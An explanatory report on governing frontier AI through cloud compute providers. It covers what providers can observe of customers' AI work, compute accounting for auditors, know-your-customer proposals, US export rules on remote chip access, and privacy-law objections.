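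The most important change could be Anthropic Direct, a plan under which Anthropic will have data centres to itself. Forlini reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years, slightly more than the minimum that Anthropic owes Google. Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. It told investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from how it uses their machines. The chokepoint argument holds that cloud providers are useful to regulators because they can observe how developers use their machines, but this ability also gives developers a reason to leave.

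Anthropic Direct is only partly self-supply, because other companies will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Those companies will know how much electricity each site draws. They may also have records of computing jobs, depending on leases that are not public. Heim and colleagues' rule would need to define whether the landlord or the tenant is the provider in such a case.

A developer that spreads its computing across several providers still depends on the large firms. Forlini lists up to $42 billion in financing for Anthropic's infrastructure from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic can draw on a credit facility from Amazon only as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Neoclouds are tied to the larger firms too. CoreWeave serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so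 its rise gives a regulator only one more company to track. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and rents them out to its own customers, each company holds part of the same record.

Chips come from even fewer firms. Nvidia is the main supplier to OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI notes from Nvidia's disclosures that four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. A developer can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by using Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, but then it depends on Google or Amazon. Chip sellers are therefore a narrower chokepoint than cloud firms, and they also sell to developers that supply their own computing power. They could tell an auditor roughly how many chips a developer's supplier bought, but they don't run the machines and have no records of what the developer did with them.

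### Where the data centres are

A government can compel a provider if the company or its buildings are in its jurisdiction. For most frontier AI, that government is the American one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a dataset of 500 large systems and put the shares at about 75% and 15%. All seven firms on the regulator's list are American, and the five largest sites are in the US.

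British and European regulators can set conditions for companies that sell to their citizens, and may obtain documents that way, but they cannot send inspectors to Memphis unannounced. They would need the cooperation of the US government or the owner to make the short-notice visits that AAL-4 requires, as would a European auditor.

Much less is known about where Chinese developers train and run their models. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China set out to test this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, a Chinese firm can train a large model without any American provider. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent both develop models and run large data centres, so China has its own developers that supply their own computing power. Only the Chinese government can require them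 to report.

Some Chinese AI work takes place abroad, where other governments might have some authority over it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. That gives them a reason to rent foreign data centres, but nobody has published how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that if American providers track this, they do not tell the public or, as far as its author knows, the US government.

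Heim and colleagues argue that their scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Malaysia is an obvious country to include. It has some of the largest AI data centres outside the US, and smugglers appear to use it as a route into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute and slightly more than xAI was using at the time.

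## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's AI work?

As Heim and colleagues argued in 2024, a cloud provider can probably work out what kind of job a customer is running, and how much compute it has used, without seeing the customer's code or data. Later research largely supports both points, but it also shows that their argument depends on some conditions.

### The four roles

Security is the first of the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for providers. It means guarding the building, keeping the machines' basic software up to date and controlling the network. They think good providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Security also depends on the customer, since a provider can't stop a developer's staff from being careless with passwords.

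Keeping records requires the least from providers, because they already do it for billing. The records can help a government follow trends in AI, connect a large computing job to a legal entity, and, after an incident, reconstruct what happened.

To verify a developer's claim, a provider has to check it actively. If a developer claims that it trained several small models rather than one large one, for example, the provider would compare that claim with its own readings and flag any mismatch. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

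Providers can already enforce rules by closing a customer's account, but they can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, so that a provider can report a violation and leave the response to a regulator.

An independent auditor mostly needs the records and the verification. It has little use for the power to switch a customer off, and that power could hinder the audit, because a developer will be warier of releasing records if it might lose its computing as a result.

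### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to learn what data they collect. The table is based on their findings. A node is a single computer in a data centre, usually with several AI chips.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already hold it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting, unless the customer gives false details |
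| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Which machines worked together, and roughly how hard |
| Node | How busy each chip is, traffic to and from its memory | Some do | What kind of job it was, and a closer estimate of the compute used |
| Code and data | Software, training data, model settings | No, by design | What the customer trained, on what data, and which tests it ran |

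Billing data is the hardest for a customer to falsify, because the provider set up the machines and knows how long the customer had them. But billing data contains very little about what the customer did with them.

Node data is more informative but harder to get. A provider often runs its own software underneath the customer's and can take readings through it. Under a "bare metal" contract, the customer controls all the software on the machine, and the provider controls only the network and the building. So two developers with identical chips could differ considerably in how much their providers can see.

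### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. Regulators care most about whether the customer is training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, such as simulating the weather.

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could check what customers use its machines for. The provider first lists the hardware set-ups it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, which rules out nearly all its customers. It runs or simulates known jobs on each set-up and records the readings. It then uses the readings to develop rules of thumb, or train a small machine-learning model, for telling the jobs apart. When a customer rents one of the listed set-ups, the provider confirms the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. It compares the answer with the readings, and a person looks into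 doubtful cases.

In 2024 they expected frontier training to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, has to communicate constantly with the outside world.

The evidence for this was thin when they wrote. Classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy in research settings, but mostly on jobs the researchers had run themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification among its open questions.

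The results have since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different workloads on nine Nvidia chip models. Once a second they took nine routine readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

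The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The classifier would probably catch all 20, but it would also raise about 30 false alarms, so most of the jobs it flagged would not be training runs. A real provider should do better, because it could watch a frontier training run for weeks, whereas Rahman and Tajdari scored 30-second samples. The provider could also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it might then miss more training runs.

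A customer might try to disguise its training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this too, and their classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, even for kinds of disguise missing from the classifier's training data. On single chips, its worst result was below 50%. The multi-chip figure is more relevant to frontier training, which uses thousands of connected chips, although their largest tests used only eight.

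All this assumes the readings are genuine. A customer that rents machines usually doesn't control their lowest-level software, so the provider has some reason to trust what it reads. A developer that owns its data centres controls everything and could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work on such a developer only if the chips themselves protected the readings from tampering.

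An auditor could instead measure a chip's power draw with its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took readings while it ran 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of power draw, their classifier could distinguish between training a model, running one and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Disguising the training made it between 28% and 69% slower, which would be a large added expense for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

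The sensor's readings don't pass through the developer's software, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer to report them accurately. But somebody has to install the sensor and probably watch over it on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, and nobody knows yet how many chips in a large data centre an auditor would need to sample.

Classification may also get harder because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns, training and running a model may come to look more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, since the model produces many answers and then learns from them. Numerical precision isn't a reliable way to tell them apart either. Some developers already train large models at low precision, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), although training was once thought to need more precise numbers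 than running a model does. A more direct test would be to check whether the weights in a chip's memory are changing, which the same report says might be feasible within three years.

### Counting the operations

Compute accounting, in Heim and colleagues' sense, means estimating how much compute a customer has used. The simplest version needs only billing data:

ceiling = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time

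Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which a customer rents for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the ceiling is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

No real job reaches its ceiling, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the customer used about 0.4 × 7.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

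Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If the customer spent the whole 90 days on one training run, that run used about three times as many operations as the threshold, which it passed after 29 days. It would have stayed below the threshold only if utilisation had averaged less than 13%. The order also required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough connections. This cluster has a peak speed of exactly 10²⁰, so one more chip would have put it above the speed threshold.

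The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the chips. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At a round 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough. A chip's peak speed varies with its version and the precision of the numbers it handles, so a rule based on operations has to specify which peak speed to use.

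A provider with access to the cluster or its nodes can replace the assumed 40% with measurements. Chips have built-in counters that record the instructions they carry out, and memory traffic gives another estimate. Power draw is a rougher guide, because a chip that uses twice the power doesn't necessarily do twice the work.

Even a perfect total would not show how many models the customer trained. The customer in the example could have used its 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train one model, to train four models with about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations each, or only to answer users' questions. The order would not have required it to report any of the four smaller models. The bill would be the same in all three cases. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total as an upper limit on any single job, and use workload classification to divide the total among jobs.

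### When several providers each hold part of the record

A provider that runs an entire job in its own data centres can add up the chips, hours and traffic across all its sites. If the job is split among three providers, each has only the record of a smaller job. They could pool their records, but these are commercially sensitive, and competitors who exchange information about customers may breach antitrust law. The best technical argument for the chokepoint hypothesis is that a single company can see more of each job when there are fewer providers.

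Heim and colleagues also argue that large training runs are hard to divide. The chips constantly exchange results, which works best when they are in one place. A new generation of models has also tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If a government set its reporting threshold just above the compute used for the current generation, a developer would have to split a training run for the next one across more than ten providers to keep every share below the threshold. Few providers have that many chips, and hiring ten of them without anybody noticing would be difficult.

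The argument about numbers works only if the threshold keeps up with the frontier. The run in the example was about three times the threshold, so splitting it evenly among four providers would keep each share below the threshold. Anthropic already uses five suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues partly allow for this by asking providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. A provider could then notice that a customer has enough chips to cross the threshold within a few months, before the customer crosses it.

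Later papers disagree about whether distance between data centres still makes a training run hard to split. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) supports Heim and colleagues, describing training as so tightly synchronised that it is very hard to move. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer methods let groups of chips communicate much less often, which makes splitting a run significantly more feasible, though it describes the likelihood of anyone trying as uncertain. It also predicts that such runs would be hard to detect unless providers share information. Most frontier training probably still takes place in very large clusters, because splitting it slows it down. But regulators can no longer assume that splitting a run will stay difficult, so it is more important that somebody can combine the providers' records.

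### What the records leave out

A provider's records don't show whether a model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues use compute as a warning sign because new abilities and their risks tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. They add that thresholds need regular review, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Two models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could differ enormously in how well they answer questions about viruses, even though their power readings would look much the same.

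Safety tests are no easier for a provider to see. A test usually consists of putting questions to a finished model, so the provider would record only what looks like a short period of ordinary use. It could not tell whether the questions were about nerve agents or something harmless, whether the developer chose only easy ones, or whether anybody acted on the results. Many of the changes that worry auditors most are also hard to see. Brundage and colleagues give the example of disabling a safety feature, which can have serious consequences but uses hardly any compute.

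The records are therefore useful mainly for checking whether a developer has left something out. An auditor who learns of a large unexplained training run still has to get access to the model and test it.

### How an auditor could use the records

At lower assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues think, auditors will probably have to take a developer's compute figures on trust.

To reach the AAL-3 finding that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, an auditor has to account for all the compute a developer had, not just the runs it disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the aim as matching total compute use to declared uses, ideally until the declared uses explain 100% of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same idea to proving that a forbidden run did not take place. A developer can do this by showing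 what every job in its data centres was, that none contributed to a forbidden run, and that the jobs together account for the full capacity, which leaves no compute for such a run.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example declares three uses of its cluster: 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model it has disclosed, 0.5 × 10²⁶ for experiments and 0.6 × 10²⁶ for answering users' questions. That makes 2.7 × 10²⁶. What the auditor can conclude depends on which of the provider's records it gets:

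| Provider's evidence | Total to explain | Declared uses | Unexplained | Could it hide a run of 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing data only | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Measured use | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ | No, if the declared uses are genuine |

Billing data would give the auditor a useful independent check on how many chips the developer had. But to rule out a hidden run, the auditor would also need data on how heavily the developer used those chips, which not every provider collects.

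The auditor then has to test whether the declared uses are genuine, because a developer could hide a training run by overstating how much computing its experiments used. Workload classification helps with this. If the provider's readings show that the cluster spent a fifth of its time answering users' questions, and the developer declared about that much, the declaration becomes more believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes another safeguard: count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, so that a developer can't explain away spare hours by claiming its software was slow.

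The auditor must also do this for every supplier. If five providers each had an unexplained 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the total would be 2 × 10²⁶, twice the threshold, even though each provider's amount was below it.

To rule out a training run of a given size, an auditor must account for a larger share of a large developer's compute than of a small one's. A developer with 1 million chips like those in the example, at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be 0.8% of that, so the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the developer's compute to rule one out. Auditors could agree on a higher threshold for the largest developers, but the finding would then rule out only runs above that threshold.

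### Who would have to agree

Brundage and colleagues list compute records among the things a developer may show its auditor, such as logs of how it allocated its chips and a comparison of declared and logged use. They also list inquiries to outside parties, which could include a letter to a cloud provider. Financial auditors similarly ask a client's bank to confirm the client's balance.

A bank normally answers an auditor's letter about a client because the client has authorised it to, and a cloud provider would need the same permission. Providers share records with others for some purposes, such as preventing fraud, and comply with enforceable government requests, but a private auditor cannot make an enforceable request. The simplest solution is for the developer to instruct each of its providers in writing to answer the auditor's questions directly, since figures relayed by the developer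 are no longer independent evidence.

A developer could refuse access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company does this without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A refusal would then at least appear in the audit report. The provider might also object, because its records could reveal prices, spare capacity or facts about other customers. An auditor could avoid most of these objections by asking only for chip counts, hours and average utilisation.

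A government could also authorize auditors directly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose "compute provisioning audits" to check how much computing capacity cloud providers have supplied to their customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could conduct these itself or accredit auditors to do so, although no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method moderately effective and fairly intrusive. The audits would be for enforcing export controls, so a safety auditor would still need the developer's consent or a separate law to use the same records.

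## Do know-your-customer rules work better when there are few cloud firms?

Know-your-customer rules for the largest training runs probably do work better when there are few cloud firms, because a government has fewer firms to supervise and a customer who wants to avoid the rules has fewer providers to choose from. This advantage shrinks as the rules extend to smaller customers, and the US rule now in force covers fairly small ones. That rule also depends more on who makes AI chips than on who rents them out, and it doesn't require anyone to audit frontier developers.

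### A scheme borrowed from banking

American banks must identify their customers and the people who own or control them, look harder at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for firms that sell very large amounts of compute.

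They had two main aims. The first was to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips they could not buy. The second was to tell the government early which developers, including American ones, were training the most powerful models, so that officials could discuss the risks with them.

Under this scheme, the government sets a threshold at about the total number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and revises it regularly. Providers track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crosses it, the provider collects proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the identity of anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or substantially controls it. The provider checks these details against government registries and records what the customer says the compute is for. It reports customers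 who match a "high-risk" profile, such as those whose funding is unclear. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.

A new unit in the US Department of Commerce would run the scheme, and American diplomats would try to persuade other countries to adopt similar ones. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They argued that renting out chips gives the US more control than selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off access at any time, while an exporter can't recall a chip that has shipped.

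The paper suggests that if the government made AI companies' safety commitments compulsory, a cloud provider could confirm that a customer was complying before letting it use the chips. An audit report would be an obvious form of proof, and by requiring one, cloud firms would be enforcing a demand for audits. None of the US rules that followed included anything like this.

### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would impose the two duties Executive Order 14110 envisaged for cloud providers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that the reports on training would cover only large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

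The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because its identity checks had no minimum size. A provider would have had to collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses from every foreign customer, even for a free trial. But the rule was narrower in its treatment of Americans, since a provider had no further duties for an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. An American developer could therefore have trained a very dangerous model on rented machines without its provider reporting anything, although Executive Order 14110 separately required developers to report their own largest runs.

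Independent auditors would have gained little from these rules. Providers would have had to keep the identity records for at least two years after an account closed, and to prevent third parties from seeing them unless the access was lawful. The Commerce Department could have asked for an audit, but only of a provider's own identification procedures.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on training. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which are based on an older order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021. But AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and Commerce does not seem to have finalised it since.

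### From selling chips to renting them

In its last days, the Biden administration tried a wider approach with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that treated groups of countries differently. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models and imposed security obligations on approved data centres. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

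A smaller measure took effect in between. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused. The buyer in China must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks on anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places. So the US relies partly on data centres in China to screen their own customers.

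The January 2026 rule also contains the closest thing to an independent auditor in any of these measures. A laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test samples of the chips before they leave the US. This standard of independence is strict, but the laboratory checks the hardware's performance, not the models that run on it.

None of this settled whether renting out a chip counted as exporting it. The Bureau had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally rent a Chinese company chips that an exporter could not ship to China without a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some of those past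 arrangements were legal.

### How the rule now in force works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Section 744.24 sets the licence requirement for data centres that supply "significant" compute to Chinese and certain other companies. The requirement applies to the chips, so it covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports.

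These companies are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

Under US export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes both certainty and awareness that the fact is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to find out. A chip seller who asks no questions about a data centre's tenants therefore takes a risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which amounts to a know-your-customer duty even though the rule is formally about licences.

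The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre begins to serve a Chinese company on a large scale, even long after it bought its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 units is easier to grasp in chips. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

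TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

chips needed = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

This fits the January rule, which places the H200, a chip with the same peak speed and more memory, below 21,000.

A cluster of about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each, is small by current standards. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the round figure used earlier for training runs, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 40% utilisation. It would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the revoked executive order required a report. Anthropic had access to more than 1,500 times as many H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

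Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents. A Chinese company that used 700 H100s for a year would stay below it, while one that used 800 for a week would seem to exceed it, even though the first would have done about 45 times as much computing. Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations, so it would rank the first company above the second.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company used 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, no single site would exceed the threshold, but the three together would, at about 14.2 million units.

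Commercial recommendation systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, are exempt, so someone will have to determine whether a Chinese customer is running a recommender or training a language model on the same kind of chip. That requires either classifying the workload or placing a good deal of trust in the customer.

The rule restricts customers based on where they are headquartered. OpenAI or Anthropic can rent a million chips without a licence under section 744.24, whatever they train and whether or not an outsider has examined it. Even a Chinese company may fall outside the rule if it rents chips that never left the US, since the rule covers exports and transfers abroad.

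| Measure | Status | Whose use of compute it covers | Threshold | Does it cover American developers renting in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Proposal by researchers | All very large customers | Total operations, at about GPT-4's level | Yes |
| Customer identification rule, January 2024 | Proposed; apparently never finalised | Foreign customers of US providers | None for identity checks; Commerce was to define one for training reports | No |
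| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | Buyers of exported chips worldwide | Varied by country | No |
| H200 licensing rule, January 2026 | In force | Buyers in China and Macau, and their remote users | Applies to each licence application | No |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Companies with headquarters in China, Macau and other listed countries | 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s | No |

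### Are a few firms easier to supervise?

Suppose that each provider has a 5% chance of failing to check its customers properly, independently of the others. With seven providers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If customers chose among equally large providers at random, the government would miss 5% of purchases on average in both cases. But a customer who wants to hide will look for a provider that doesn't check properly, and is much more likely to find one among fifty than among seven.

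This is a good argument for concentration, but its strength depends on the size of the order. No small provider, however careless, can supply 100,000 connected chips, but a customer who needs only 800 could use almost any of them to avoid the checks.

Large providers also tend to have more staff to check customers. Egan and Heim expected the burden of these checks to fall on firms like Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which already have the staff and money for them. Very large compute purchases usually involve negotiating with the sales team, and the provider may already check whether the customer can pay.

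Having customer records in fewer places is a weaker argument for concentration if providers can send their records to one agency. If every pair of providers had to compare customer lists, seven providers would need 21 exchanges and fifty would need 1,225. With one agency doing the matching, they would need only seven or fifty connections. However, the agency would also need reports on purchases below the threshold, because a customer could split a large order into several of these. Egan and Heim also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. They recommend that the US antitrust authorities publish guidance on what competitors may share, as the authorities have done for cybersecurity threats.

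However, when only a few firms report, the government depends heavily on each of them. If one of seven equal providers stops reporting accurately, officials lose reliable information about a seventh of the market, and they may not notice. Egan and Heim warn that cloud firms know far more about the technology than a new regulator would, and that the regulator could end up serving the firms it supervises. The regulator also can't easily threaten to shut down a provider, because hospitals and banks run on the same clouds.

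### What banks' experience suggests

The history of bank reporting is better evidence about enforcement than about concentration. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The US had thousands of banks at the time, so a country can get firms in a fragmented industry to report if it is willing to penalize those that don't.

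Customers adapted too. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their deposits across days and accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Others hid behind shell companies, and the Treasury was still writing new rules about company ownership half a century after the reporting began. Developers of large models would have similar options, though shell companies are less useful to a customer that needs a noticeable share of the world's AI chips.

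The costs of financial crime compliance are large and fall mostly on private firms. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. The US figure is about 178 times the proposed 2024 budget of $229 million for FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives the reports. The compliance estimate covers more than identity checks, and it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has some interest in a large number.

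These figures provide little evidence about whether the rules reduce crime. A rise in reports after a fine shows that banks became more afraid of regulators, and some of the extra reports may have been useless. Anyone who cites banking as proof that know-your-customer rules work should say that this evidence is about compliance.

Cloud reporting should be far cheaper than bank reporting, at least for frontier training, because only a few companies would be involved and each would have few customers to check. A bank has to watch millions of accounts for suspicious transactions that look much like ordinary ones. There are very few innocent reasons to rent 100,000 AI chips, and a provider can spend weeks checking each customer who does.

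### Who bears the cost

Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, software and trained staff, which don't grow in proportion to sales. A programme that costs $2 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a neocloud with revenue of $20 million, but only 0.01% at a hyperscaler with revenue of $20 billion. A rule meant to take advantage of a concentrated market could therefore make it more concentrated.

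Microsoft publicly called for know-your-customer rules for AI compute in 2023. Egan and Heim count this as industry goodwill. It may well be, but a large company that could meet the requirement more easily than its smaller rivals would also be likely to support it.

Heim and colleagues reply that a high threshold limits the effect on competition because it spares ordinary customers and the firms that serve only them. That holds when the threshold is set at the frontier. A provider with 2,000 chips could not host a reportable run of 10²⁶ operations in any reasonable time, so it would have little to do beyond confirming that it was too small to host one.

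The reply is much less convincing for the rules the US government has written. The 2024 proposal required identity checks on every foreign account, though it eased the burden by letting firms fit their procedures to their size, letting resellers adopt a larger provider's programme and proposing a consortium to share tools with small firms. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is about 760 H100s, which many neoclouds can supply, and any of them with a large Chinese customer has to investigate that customer's ownership and perhaps apply for a licence.

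The November rule could favour the American hyperscalers more directly. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore send chips to a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs for the same chips. As a result, an auditor in Kuala Lumpur may have fewer alternatives to renting from a hyperscaler.

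The exemption makes sense for export control because American companies are easier for the US government to supervise. But it is also a case where chokepoint policy could make the dependence problem worse.

### Privacy objections

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argued that the 2024 proposal would violate two federal statutes. The Stored Communications Act protects basic subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and means of payment, and SIIA said the government could obtain it only through legal process. The second statute generally requires a court order to use a pen register, a device that records who is communicating with whom, and SIIA argued that continuously logging foreign customers' internet addresses would amount to using one. It added that an executive order cannot override an act of Congress.

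The objection is strong against a rule that the executive branch makes alone. The best answer is for Congress to pass a law, as it did for banks. A provider might also write customer consent into its contracts, since both statutes recognise consent as an exception. But SIIA argued that none of the exceptions to the Stored Communications Act was relevant, and a court might doubt that consent is valid if the government told the provider to demand it.

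A better-designed rule could avoid much of the pen-register problem by collecting less data. Egan and Heim intend their scheme to work from billing information such as chip-hours. But their examples of warning signs include internet addresses in a country of concern and large data flows to or from one, which a provider can notice only by watching traffic. Dropping these signs would make disguised Chinese customers harder to find but would hardly affect the detection of large training runs.

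An act of Congress must still comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping duties and domestic transaction reports against a Fourth Amendment challenge. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it ruled that customers had no protected expectation of privacy in records held by their banks. The Court has since become more cautious. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a person's phone location history, even though a phone company held the records.

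A report that a named company used 100,000 chips for 90 days looks much more like a bank record than a map of someone's movements. Second-by-second readings from a customer's machines would be harder to defend because they reveal more about the customer's work. A carefully written statute would probably limit routine reports to identity and total use, and let providers challenge demands for more detail.

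The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure to governments more than disclosure to private parties. It generally allows a provider to give customer records, other than the contents of communications, to anyone outside government. So the Act, which SIIA cited in opposing mandatory reports to officials, would not stop a provider from giving chip counts and hours to an independent auditor. The provider would still need the developer's permission.

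### Customers who move abroad

Like Heim and colleagues, Egan and Heim expected strict rules in one country to push some customers abroad, especially those who value privacy. Concentration slows this because few foreign firms can replace a hyperscaler, but a wealthy developer could still pay somebody to build a data centre elsewhere.

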